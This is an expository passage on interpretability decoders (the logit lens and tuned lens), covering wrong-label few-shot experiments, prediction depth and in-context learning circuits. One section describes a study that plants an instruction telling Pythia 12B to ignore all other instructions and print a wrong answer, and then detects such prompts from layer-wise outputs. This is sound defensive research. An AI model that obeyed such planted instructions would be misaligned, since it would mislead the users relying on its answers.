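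## The wrong-label experiment with a trained decoder, and other benchmarks

Halawi and colleagues could run their wrong-label experiment only on models whose middle layers the logit lens can decode, which excluded BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues repeated it on those models with the tuned lens, a decoder trained separately for each layer. They also used the tuned lens on other benchmarks to detect prompts with a planted instruction and to measure how hard a question is for a model. In these tests and later ones by other researchers, the depth at which an answer settles varies with the benchmark and sometimes with the decoder.

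### Bias and drift

A decoder is biased if its average prediction over many texts differs from the model's average final prediction. The prediction for a single text should change with depth, because later layers add information, but these changes should cancel out over many texts. Suppose a middle layer gives "the" an average probability of 20 percent and the final layer gives it 4 percent. Anyone could predict this fall before seeing the text, so it reflects the decoder and not information that the later layers added about the text.

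At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias is 4 to 5 bits, which means the average probability of a typical token is off by a factor of 16 to 32. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction is often the input token. At the answer position of the film-review prompt, that token would be the colon after "Sentiment", which doesn't help distinguish the two labels.

The second fault is representational drift, meaning that hidden states vary along different directions at different depths. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly the states vary in each direction. Matrices from layers farther apart were less similar, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers before it. A few dimensions also have very large values, but only at some depths. Training fits the model's unembedding matrix to final-layer states, so using it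 on states that vary along other directions can decode them incorrectly.

Calibrated accuracy can correct for a constant bias towards one label, but not for drift. If favourable and unfavourable reviews differ only along a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding matrix's output, both get the same label probabilities, so no threshold can separate them.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

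A better stand-in for the remaining updates than the logit lens's zero is their average over many texts:

b_ℓ = E[h_L − h_ℓ]

Write LogitLens(h) for softmax(W_U norm(h)). Decoding with LogitLens(h_ℓ + b_ℓ) restores the constant that the later layers usually add. Adding a vector cannot undo a change of directions, however, so the tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

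Belrose and colleagues learn A_ℓ and b_ℓ together, so the learned b_ℓ need not equal the average update. For each layer, they minimize

loss_ℓ = E[D_KL(p ‖ p_ℓ)] = E[Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / p_ℓ(v))]

Here p is the model's final distribution, p_ℓ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer ℓ, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and E is an average over token positions in ordinary text. The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is large when the lens gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under p. Training doesn't change the model's weights, and it needs no labelled data because the target is the model's output.

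In the toy model from the film-review example, suppose the network stores the state (0.6, 1.2) rotated by a quarter turn, as (−1.2, 0.6), and rotates it back in a later layer. The logit lens would score "positive" at −1.2, "negative" at 0.6 and "the" at −0.6, so "negative" would be the top token. A tuned lens whose matrix reverses the rotation would recover (0.6, 1.2) and the original scores, with "the" on top.

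The lens applies the same map to every prompt, one token position at a time. It cannot read a label from an earlier demonstration, so any label it decodes at the answer position must be based on information already at that position. But it can learn what the later layers usually do, so its output is partly a forecast. It may therefore skip intermediate content, as Pettyjohn and colleagues note, and in early layers it tends to decode frequent tokens, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found.

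Each matrix has about 2.6 million entries in the largest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 1,600 numbers. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set for a model in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors, but the number of entries to train grows with the square of the hidden state's length. Pettyjohn and colleagues wanted decoders at 482 points in Llama-3.3-70B, including attention and MLP outputs, and ordinary tuned lenses would have needed 32 billion parameters. They reduced the total to about half a billion by building each matrix as the identity plus a product of two thin matrices.

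### How much training changes a reading

On ordinary text, the tuned lens improves decoding mostly at the early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) decoded about 205,000 tokens in a 12-layer model and counted how often the true next token ranked first. At layer 5, counting from 0, the logit lens was right 8.6 percent of the time and the tuned lens 16.2 percent. By layer 10 the gap was under three percentage points, and at the last layer both scored 39.0 percent.

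The benefit also depends on the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how readable the answers to several kinds of task were at each layer. On geography questions, the tuned lens raised Qwen's score at layer 27 from 0.002 to 0.576, removing an unexpected collapse at the end of the network. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the score at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698 but did not remove a similar collapse at the final layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a simpler version that can only rescale and shift each number in the hidden state, and readability fell slightly on at least four of six models. Because that version cannot rotate the hidden state, its failure is not evidence against a tuned lens with a full matrix. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that replacing the logit lens with a tuned one changed its results little,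 although this check used 100 prompts and a single training run.

Two tuned lenses for the same model can also give different top tokens. For GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a standard lens and one built from thin matrices with the same number of weights. The two matched the model's final output about equally well, with average KL divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but their top tokens matched only 79 percent of the time, averaged over the layers. A prediction depth computed from top tokens therefore depends partly on how the researcher built and trained the lens.

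### Checking the lens against the model

A trained decoder invites the same suspicion as a probe: it may rely on directions in the hidden state that the model itself does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing directions one at a time. To erase a direction v from a state h, they replaced the state's component along v with its average value over the dataset. They measured the direction's influence on a function f as

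σ(v; f) = E[D_KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))]

They searched for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each of these directions from the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two influences had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, so they ranked the directions in nearly the same order. No direction affected the lens strongly but the model only weakly. However, even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is slightly sensitive to some content that the lens leaves out.

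In a second check, the researchers tested whether changing the hidden state shifts the lens's output distribution and the model's in the same way. At one token position at a time in Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The resulting changes in the two distributions agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

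The researchers ran both checks on ordinary text, and the results address the suspicion fairly well there. They are weaker evidence about few-shot prompts, where a claim about a particular label still needs to be tested with its own intervention.

### Wrong labels in BLOOM and GPT-Neo

Belrose and colleagues then retested few-shot prompts with wrong labels, where Halawi and colleagues had found that middle layers often classify better than the final one. They used the same calibrated accuracy measure as the earlier study and added the models BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. For most models and tasks, at least one layer was more accurate than the final layer when the demonstrations were wrong.

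Their published curves for the three added models come from SICK, the sentence-inference dataset. In all three, accuracy with wrong demonstrations peaks at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and falls to chance by the last layer. SICK has three classes, so chance is about 0.33 and the peak is only 7 to 12 points higher. GPT-J at layer 16 beat chance by a similar margin.

Repeating the result with the tuned lens makes it less likely that the original was an accident of the logit lens. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which should make it harder to find an early answer that differs from the final one. But the lens is trained on ordinary text, which has few passages that consistently call good films "negative", so it learns that later layers usually move towards "positive" after a favourable review. It could therefore decode "positive" from a state that records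 only the review's tone, before the model has turned that tone into a label. SICK's labels are less directly linked to the wording of the input, but the same concern applies.

Models also lose some correct answers without misleading demonstrations. In the 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranked the true next token first in at least one layer for 47 percent of tokens, while the final layer was right for 39 percent. So for about 8 percent of tokens in ordinary text, an earlier layer had the right token but the final layer did not. Many of these may be lucky guesses, such as a "the" that an early layer would have produced anywhere. A wrong-label experiment therefore needs correct-label prompts as a comparison, to separate this loss from the effect of the wrong labels.

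Halawi and Steinhardt worked on both studies, so the repetition is not independent. Belrose and colleagues also repeated only the layer curves. They did not remove late attention or individual heads from BLOOM or GPT-Neo, so nobody knows whether the fall has the same cause in those models as in GPT-J.

### Few-shot prompts with a planted instruction

Belrose and colleagues tested whether prompt injection can change a model's path to an answer, as wrong demonstrations might. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model will read. The researchers gave Pythia 12B few-shot prompts from nine tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

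At every layer, they recorded the log probability of each possible answer or, for tasks with two answers, the difference between the two log probabilities. They combined these values into one list per prompt and passed the lists to two standard outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor. They fitted the detectors on normal prompts only, then tested how well they identified injected prompts in a mixed set. The score is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

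In the table, the first number in each pair comes from isolation forest and the second from local outlier factor. The baseline measures how unusual the middle layer's hidden state is, without decoding it. The last column gives accuracy without and with the attack, except for MC TACO, where it gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline | Accuracy, normal → injected |
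|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| BoolQ | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| QNLI | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
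| ARC-Easy | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens separates the prompts almost perfectly on five tasks and much less well on the other four. Belrose and colleagues connect near-perfect detection with attacks that push accuracy well below chance. That fits BoolQ, QQP, QNLI and MNLI, but not SST-2, where detection was perfect even though accuracy fell only to about chance.

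The form of the answers may also matter. In the five easy tasks, every item has the same few classes, so normal prompts produce similar lists of values and an injected one stands out. The ARC and SciQ questions each have their own answer options, so normal lists probably vary more. MC TACO, a set of questions about time, fits this explanation less well, since every item asks whether a proposed answer is plausible.

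Detection did not require following a prediction through the layers. The baseline, which uses one undecoded layer, matched or beat the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge. The detectors also received all layers at once, so a high score does not show where in the network the attack took effect.

Pettyjohn and colleagues followed the same protocol with their low-rank lenses on models of up to 70 billion parameters and found the same division between tasks. On the five easy tasks, the average AUROC was 0.997 at every scale. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.80 for ARC-Easy and 0.67 for SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

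### Prediction depth without demonstrations

Prediction depth, the layer after which the top token no longer changes, is a simple way to compare benchmarks. Belrose and colleagues used Pythia 12B to test whether the top token settles earlier on easy questions than on hard ones. Their prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained the question but no demonstrations.

The researchers rated a question as harder the later in training the model settled on its answer. Pythia's developers released 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, which are copies saved during training. For each question, the researchers found the earliest checkpoint after which the model's answer stayed the same. They then computed the Spearman correlation between that checkpoint's training step and prediction depth in the finished model, once with each lens.

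| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
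| LogiQA (logic) | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| RTE (sentence inference) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, all eleven correlations with difficulty are positive. With the logit lens, the correlations on QQP and QNLI are negative, so a researcher using only that lens would conclude that predictions settle earlier on harder questions. But the logit lens correlation is more than twice as high as the tuned lens correlation on RTE, and slightly higher on MNLI and WinoGrande.

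On six of the tasks, the two lenses differ by less than 0.08. Of the five with larger differences, four (QQP, QNLI, RTE and SST-2) have the same two classes for every item. A biased decoder could distort the results more in such tasks. If the logit lens favours "yes" throughout the middle layers, every question that the model finally answers with "yes" will seem to settle early, and every "no" late, regardless of difficulty. If the model also learned the "yes" questions later in training, the correlation would be negative. When the options change from question to question, a preference for particular words tends to average out. Belrose and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot account for every difference, because the fifth task, LogiQA, has its own options for each question.

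Accuracy on several of these tasks is also close to chance. On QNLI, which has two balanced classes, Pythia 12B gets 53 percent right. Prediction depth there measures when the model settles on a label. It can hardly measure how long the model takes to work out the answer, because the model mostly fails to do so.

### Wrong answers settle slightly later

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the model's own mistakes instead of training history in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They applied tuned lenses to five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families, on eleven multiple-choice datasets. The answers were single letters, and they compared only those letters with one another, so the score is label-restricted. They do not present the test as few-shot.

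In each model, the probability of the chosen letter rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Across models and datasets, wrong answers tended to have a slightly greater prediction depth. Kim and colleagues report that 97 percent of the correlations between error and depth were positive and that 80 percent were below 0.300. Of the 85 values they list, however, 81 (95 percent) are positive and 58 (68 percent) are below 0.300. The relationship is weak either way, because even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variance.

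The results also vary by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, the correlation is 0.449 for Llama-3-8B and 0.443 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but on BoolQ it is 0.061 and −0.168, respectively. Three of the four negative correlations are on BoolQ. BoolQ has only two possible answers, as do the tasks where the choice of lens mattered most for Pythia. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference in depth between wrong and right answers was greater on datasets where the model did better. The two larger models did not show this trend.

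Decoded layers can still help predict whether a model's answer is correct. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, using features such as entropy and the rank of the output token. The paper covered six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, but did not describe its prompts as few-shot. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the classifier judged 78 percent of answers correctly from logit-lens features, compared with 70 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

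This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' curves, in which the probability of a wrong answer jumps at the usual layer but then stays lower than that of a right answer. A prediction's confidence may therefore be much more informative about errors than the layer at which it settles. Liu and colleagues likewise found that entropy and cross-entropy at the final layer were the most useful features, although the other layers together did better than the final layer alone.

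Training the lens brought no benefit in this task. Tuned lenses were available for three of the models, and the logit lens had a slightly higher AUROC for all three on both datasets, for example 0.790 against 0.782 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the affine map adds no predictive information. A random forest also learns its own threshold for each feature at each layer, so a roughly constant decoder bias does little harm. The same bias can affect prediction depth, because it can change which token ranks first.

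Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They used the unembedding matrix to decode each generated token layer by layer, and counted the tokens whose distribution came close to the final one only in the last 15 percent of layers. On mathematics and science problems, responses with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.687 across 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two.

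This does not contradict the results on wrong letters, because Kim and colleagues measured one answer token per question, while Chen and colleagues counted tokens over a whole solution. In an example that Chen and colleagues plot, function words settle early, while answer symbols and the tokens after "+" or "=" settle late. So a solution with more calculation and less filler would have a higher share of late-settling tokens even if the model handled every kind of token as usual. The size of the correlation should also be treated with some caution, because it comes from average accuracies in five groups of responses and weakens under a looser threshold for settling.

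### Harder tasks and different models

Researchers still dispute whether models use more layers for harder problems. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared everyday text completion, school mathematics and competition mathematics in Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to find the layer where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, this was layer 40, 40 and 42 respectively, so difficulty made almost no difference. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reached the same conclusion from interventions, which don't depend on a lens.

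Hu and colleagues call their logit-lens measures somewhat unstable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, the measures gave layers 20, 1 and 24 as the points where the model finishes the three tasks. The layer 1 result was for school mathematics, which the model surely does not finish that early. More likely, the divergence curve happened to dip there.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, controlled difficulty more tightly. Their prompts were short family stories, with no solved examples, that ended just before a single-word answer such as "grandson". To find the answer, a model had to combine two to ten stated relationships. In most of the smaller models, decoded accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains of relationships. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a few other larger models, it rose several layers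 earlier for short chains. The researchers chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close a state already was to a readable answer, whereas a tuned lens would show what the state was likely to become.

One result from Curth and colleagues matters for wrong-label experiments because accuracy fell by the final layer with no false demonstration in the prompt. On the ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank line of underscores. They suspect this happened because their prompts did not use the format of the model's later training. Their accuracy measure counted an answer as correct only if the right word ranked above every other token in the vocabulary, so a shift toward a different format could lower it. Calibrated accuracy would not count such a shift as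 an error if it lowered all the answer words equally.

Instruction tuning also changes when a model's predictions settle. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, again without a few-shot design. Zhou measured the KL divergence between the distribution decoded at each layer and the model's own final distribution. The instruction-tuned versions stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network. When Zhou matched tokens on the confidence and entropy of the final prediction, the instruction-tuned versions were still further away in the late layers, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and nearly twice that, 0.762 nats, with the tuned lens (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

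Part of this delay comes from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. When Zhou ran the same text through the models, the instruction-tuned versions differed from the pretrained ones by 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 without it. Two few-shot experiments on the same instruction-tuned model could therefore find different settling depths because one used the template and the other did not.

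## Labels that carry meaning and labels that do not

The word "positive" describes a favourable review even without demonstrations, but the letter "A" does not. Halawi and colleagues used this difference to test whether a model given permuted labels simply learns new names for the classes. In a version of SST-2, the film-review dataset, they labelled favourable reviews "A" and unfavourable ones "B". They then swapped the letters in the demonstrations, as they had swapped the words, and decoded GPT-J layer by layer.

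Early layers decoded to the true class more often than chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were letters, although accuracy with the letters still fell in later layers. Halawi and colleagues take the difference between the two label sets as evidence against simple renaming.

The fall in accuracy at late layers means something different when the labels are letters. Nothing outside the prompt makes "A" the right answer for a favourable review, so demonstrations that consistently use "B" for favourable reviews contain no mistake. A model that learns from them will answer "B", which is an error according to the experimenter's key. Accuracy below 50 percent on this task is therefore a sign that the model has learned from the demonstrations.

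### Why the class can be present at chance accuracy

Let w_A and w_B be the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two letters. Leaving normalization aside, the logit lens scores "A" above "B" by

(w_A − w_B) · h_ℓ

Suppose the hidden states for favourable and unfavourable reviews differ by a vector v at layer ℓ. Replacing an unfavourable review with a favourable one then changes the difference between the scores for A and B by (w_A − w_B) · v. This change is zero if v is orthogonal to w_A − w_B, however long v is. The same v can have a large component along the difference between the rows for "positive" and "negative". The same hidden state can therefore give the right answer when the experimenter compares the scores for the words, but an answer no better than chance when comparing those for the letters.

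Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, found class information in Mistral-7B that the logit lens missed. They replaced the SST-2 labels with arbitrary digits and applied the logit lens across the layers. It returned fragments such as "unge" and "verso", but no clear sentiment words. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and decoded the leading component of the middle-layer states. This produced sentiment words, with the strongest match at layer 15 of 32.

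A direction can be readable even when the state is unreadable, because principal component analysis first subtracts the average state. That average contains what all the prompts share and probably dominates the ordinary logit-lens output. Selection may also have helped, since Sun and colleagues compared three components per layer with a list of task words and kept the best match.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. They added the component for negative sentiment to the layer-15 state in amounts from −10 to 10. The score of the arbitrary label for negative reviews rose from about 14.3 to 16.5, while the score of the other label fell from about 16.5 to 14.4. Later layers evidently turned a direction related to sentiment into a label unrelated to sentiment outside the prompt.

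### Solving the task, then choosing the word

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that models generally first use an inference function to work out the answer in a form that does not depend on the label words, then use a verbalization function to convert that answer into the label word that the prompt uses.

The researchers tested this with activation patching between two few-shot prompts. In one version, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The source prompt uses the labels "true" and "false", and the receiving prompt uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The prompts have different queries, chosen so that the model answers "true" to the source prompt and "dog" to the receiving prompt. They then copied the hidden state at the answer position from the source run into the same layer of the receiving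 run.

If the output is still "dog", the copied state did not yet contain a usable answer. If it is "true", the copied state already contained the source run's output word. The output "cat" supports the proposal, because it combines the source run's answer with the receiving prompt's labels, and neither run would produce it alone. Tao and colleagues call the share of such outputs the flip rate. They consider 70 percent adequate and 90 percent very strong.

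In Gemma-7B, patches at layers 1 to 17 mostly left "dog" unchanged. At layers 18 to 20, nearly all label sets reached a flip rate of at least 70 percent. From layer 21 on, "true" gradually took over. The table gives the approximate layers at which patching produced the combined answer, for prompts with 8 to 32 demonstrations.

| Model | Layers in model | Sentence inference, "cat"/"dog" | Film reviews, "cat"/"dog" | News topics, "a" to "d" |
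|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–19 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 15–19 | 17 | 16–18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 24–29 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 34–52 | 39–52 | 35–47 |

On MultiNLI, the main sentence-inference dataset, each model's first effective layer was the same for all seven pairs of label words. Its last effective layer varied by at most three layers across the six pairs other than "true" and "false". When both prompts used "true" and "false", patches stayed effective through the last layer tested, because the source run's word was then also the expected answer. The Mistral results agree well with those of Sun and colleagues, who used a different method. Their sentiment component was clearest at layer 15, and the attention heads that most affected the answer, mainly in layers 18 and 19, attended to the demonstrations' labels. When the researchers swapped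 the attention that 20 of these heads gave to the two labels, accuracy fell from about 100 percent to 11 percent.

The flips might also occur because the copied state carries only the content of the source query, which the receiving run then classifies itself. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the two runs different tasks but the same labels, "true" and "false". The receiving task was always sentence inference, while the source task was, for example, to decide whether the second sentence contained a negation. The receiving prompt contained no information about the negation task, so the receiving run could give that task's answer only if the copied state already contained it.

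In all but one setting, flip rates rose well above 50 percent before the layers at which the label-word patches stopped working. This makes the alternative unlikely, but the results are less clear than those of the first test because the flip rates peaked at different layers for different tasks, and the models did badly on some tasks. Gemma-7B got only 59 percent right on negation and 58 percent on whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first.

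Tao and colleagues got similar results with a probe that they trained on Gemma-7B's states from "true"/"false" prompts and applied to prompts with other label words. Its accuracy was high at layers 15 to 20 and fell to chance in the last eight layers. So in the middle layers, a single probe can identify the class whatever label words the prompt uses.

These findings suggest another explanation for the result of the "A"/"B" test. The logit lens would give different curves even if a model processed swapped words and letters in the same way, because the label-independent answer resembles the word "positive" more than the letter "A".

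### How a label reaches the answer position

Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe how information from the demonstrations reaches the answer. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets, mostly with four demonstrations. They divide the process into three steps:

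1. **Encoding.** Attention collects the content of each input at the token just before its label, such as the colon after "Sentiment". For the query, this token is the answer position.
2. **Merging.** Each label token in the demonstrations takes in the content stored at the token before it. The state at "positive" then holds both the word and a summary of its review.
3. **Retrieval and copying.** The answer position attends to the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query and copies information from them. False induction heads do the same when the labels are wrong.

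For the first step, Cho and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each class over 256 labelled examples and assigned every new state to the class with the nearest average. This centroid classifier was accurate at the token before the label. The encoding developed over roughly the first 28 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers. For the second step, they measured attention from each label to the token before it. Correct and wrong labels received almost the same result, so the merging does not depend on whether the label fits. For the third step, they found heads that attend strongly from the answer position to the labels, but more than half of these heads did not favour the correct label.

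In every layer of Llama 3 8B, they also removed the attention links that each step needs. The intact model scored 68.55 percent, compared with 50.65 percent without demonstrations and 32.50 percent for random guessing.

| Links removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after removing as many random links |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to the answer position | −28.38 | −0.55 |
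| Token before the label to the label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Labels to the answer position | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Cho and colleagues call the circuit dominant, but the evidence is uneven. Encoding is clearly essential, while blocking the merging step lowers the score by only 3.42 points. With no attention from the labels to the answer position, the model still scores about 58 percent, nearly 8 points more than without demonstrations, so the demonstrations must also help in some other way.

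Cho and colleagues discuss several such bypasses. In one, which they call direct decoding, the running sum of updates carries the encoded query straight to the unembedding matrix, and the model copies no label from the demonstrations. This would let the model use its ordinary knowledge that a warm review is "positive". It could also add a bias if the state holds little information about the query.

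### Comparing the steps with logit-lens results

The three steps and the bypass imply different logit-lens results at the answer position for correct, swapped and arbitrary labels.

| Process | Correct "positive"/"negative" | Swapped "positive"/"negative" | "A"/"B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the query, read by direct decoding | True class may lead | True class may lead | Neither letter leads |
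| Merging | No immediate change | No immediate change | No immediate change |
| Retrieval and copying | True class gains | Wrong class gains | Letter shown with similar inputs gains |

Merging happens at the demonstrations' labels, so a lens at the answer position can detect its results only after the third step.

GPT-J's results fit the table well. With permuted labels, its accuracy at layer 16 was about 11 points above guessing. Retrieval would push the answer towards the wrong class, so this advantage probably comes from the encoded query. On SST-2, the early advantage disappears when letters replace the label words, as expected under direct decoding.

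Llama 3 8B fits this pattern less well. Cho and colleagues decoded it on SST-2 with natural labels, and accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100 percent around layer 18 of 32. By then all three steps had taken place, so the encoding alone was not readable as a label word. The scoring method may explain part of the difference from GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which can detect a small shift in a label's probability even when the other label remains more probable, while Cho and colleagues compared the label probabilities directly.

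Their results for Llama 3 70B give an idea of how much the logit lens misses. At layer 34, the unembedding matrix gave 49.29 percent accuracy, while the centroid classifier gave 84.27 percent. Not all of this 35-point difference is due to the lens. At the final layer, where the lens reproduces the model's own output, the centroid classifier still led by 83.24 to 66.19 percent, a gap about half as large as at layer 34. The classifier learned from 256 labelled examples and the prompt contained only four, so the classifier could pick up each dataset's labelling habits much better.

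The timing of the third step is harder to reconcile with Tao and colleagues' results. In Llama 3 70B, retrieval was strongest at layer 31. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a state copied at layer 34 or later could still produce "cat" instead of "true". If the heads near layer 31 had already determined the label word, the output would have been "true". Those heads may mostly copy the content of similar inputs, while later heads supply the word. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, and neither tested this explanation directly.

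### Swapped and meaningless labels in newer models

Final answers suggest that swapped labels are harder to learn than arbitrary ones, as would be expected if the ordinary meaning of a label word affects the answer. In Krishna Kumar's test with eight swapped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the swap on 52.6 percent of SST-2 reviews and 51.6 percent of reviews from IMDb, another film-review dataset. With correct labels, it scored 92.5 and 93.7 percent. In Tao and colleagues' experiment with "cat" and "dog" as labels, Mistral-7B scored 78 percent on IMDb with 16 demonstrations. Part of the difference between the swapped and arbitrary results may come from the prompts or the models.

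Krishna Kumar concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn swapped labels, and cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one. Those labels always differ, so any model would score zero. The other figures support a weaker conclusion, that eight demonstrations are not enough for the models to swap the labels completely. Scores on the sentiment tasks fell by 5 to 10 points with one swapped demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, so the effect was still growing.

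*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by scoring answers against the swapped labels. Every model it tested learned the swapped tasks to some degree, including Mamba2-1.3B, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens. Attention-based models improved the most as the number of demonstrations grew. These results are compatible with Krishna Kumar's figures, since a model can follow swapped labels increasingly often without following them every time.

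Size makes a clear difference with arbitrary labels. On RTE, a sentence-inference dataset, Tao and colleagues measured these accuracies.

| Model | "true"/"false" | "cat"/"dog" | "foo"/"bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 81.9% | 75.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 81.3% | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 85.7% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.4% | 83.5% | 83.0% |

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the two smaller models lose 19 and 25 points, while the larger ones lose about 2. Tao and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jerry Wei and colleagues, in which larger models followed flipped labels more readily. Cho and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger hidden states leave less overlap between the meaning of a label and the content of an input, so the two interfere less.

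Labels can also be meaningless in the stronger sense that they have no consistent link to the inputs. Liu gave four models demonstrations in which "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" appeared at random after descriptions of animals. The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog", the correct answer. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of possible answers.

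Liu's own results with real animal names do not fully support this. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", "dog" still received a probability of 0.345 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.409 in Qwen3-8B, though only 0.035 in Pythia-1B. Two of the three models could apparently continue a list of animals with one the prompt had not named. A low probability for "dog" after nonsense labels is therefore better evidence of which words the model expects than of whether it recognized a dog.

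### Frequency, spelling and length

Some label words are much more common than others in ordinary text. A decoder that favours common tokens, as the tuned lens does in early layers, can rank a common label above a rare one regardless of the query. Calibrated accuracy removes this preference if it is constant. None of these experiments varied how common a label word is while keeping its meaning fixed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

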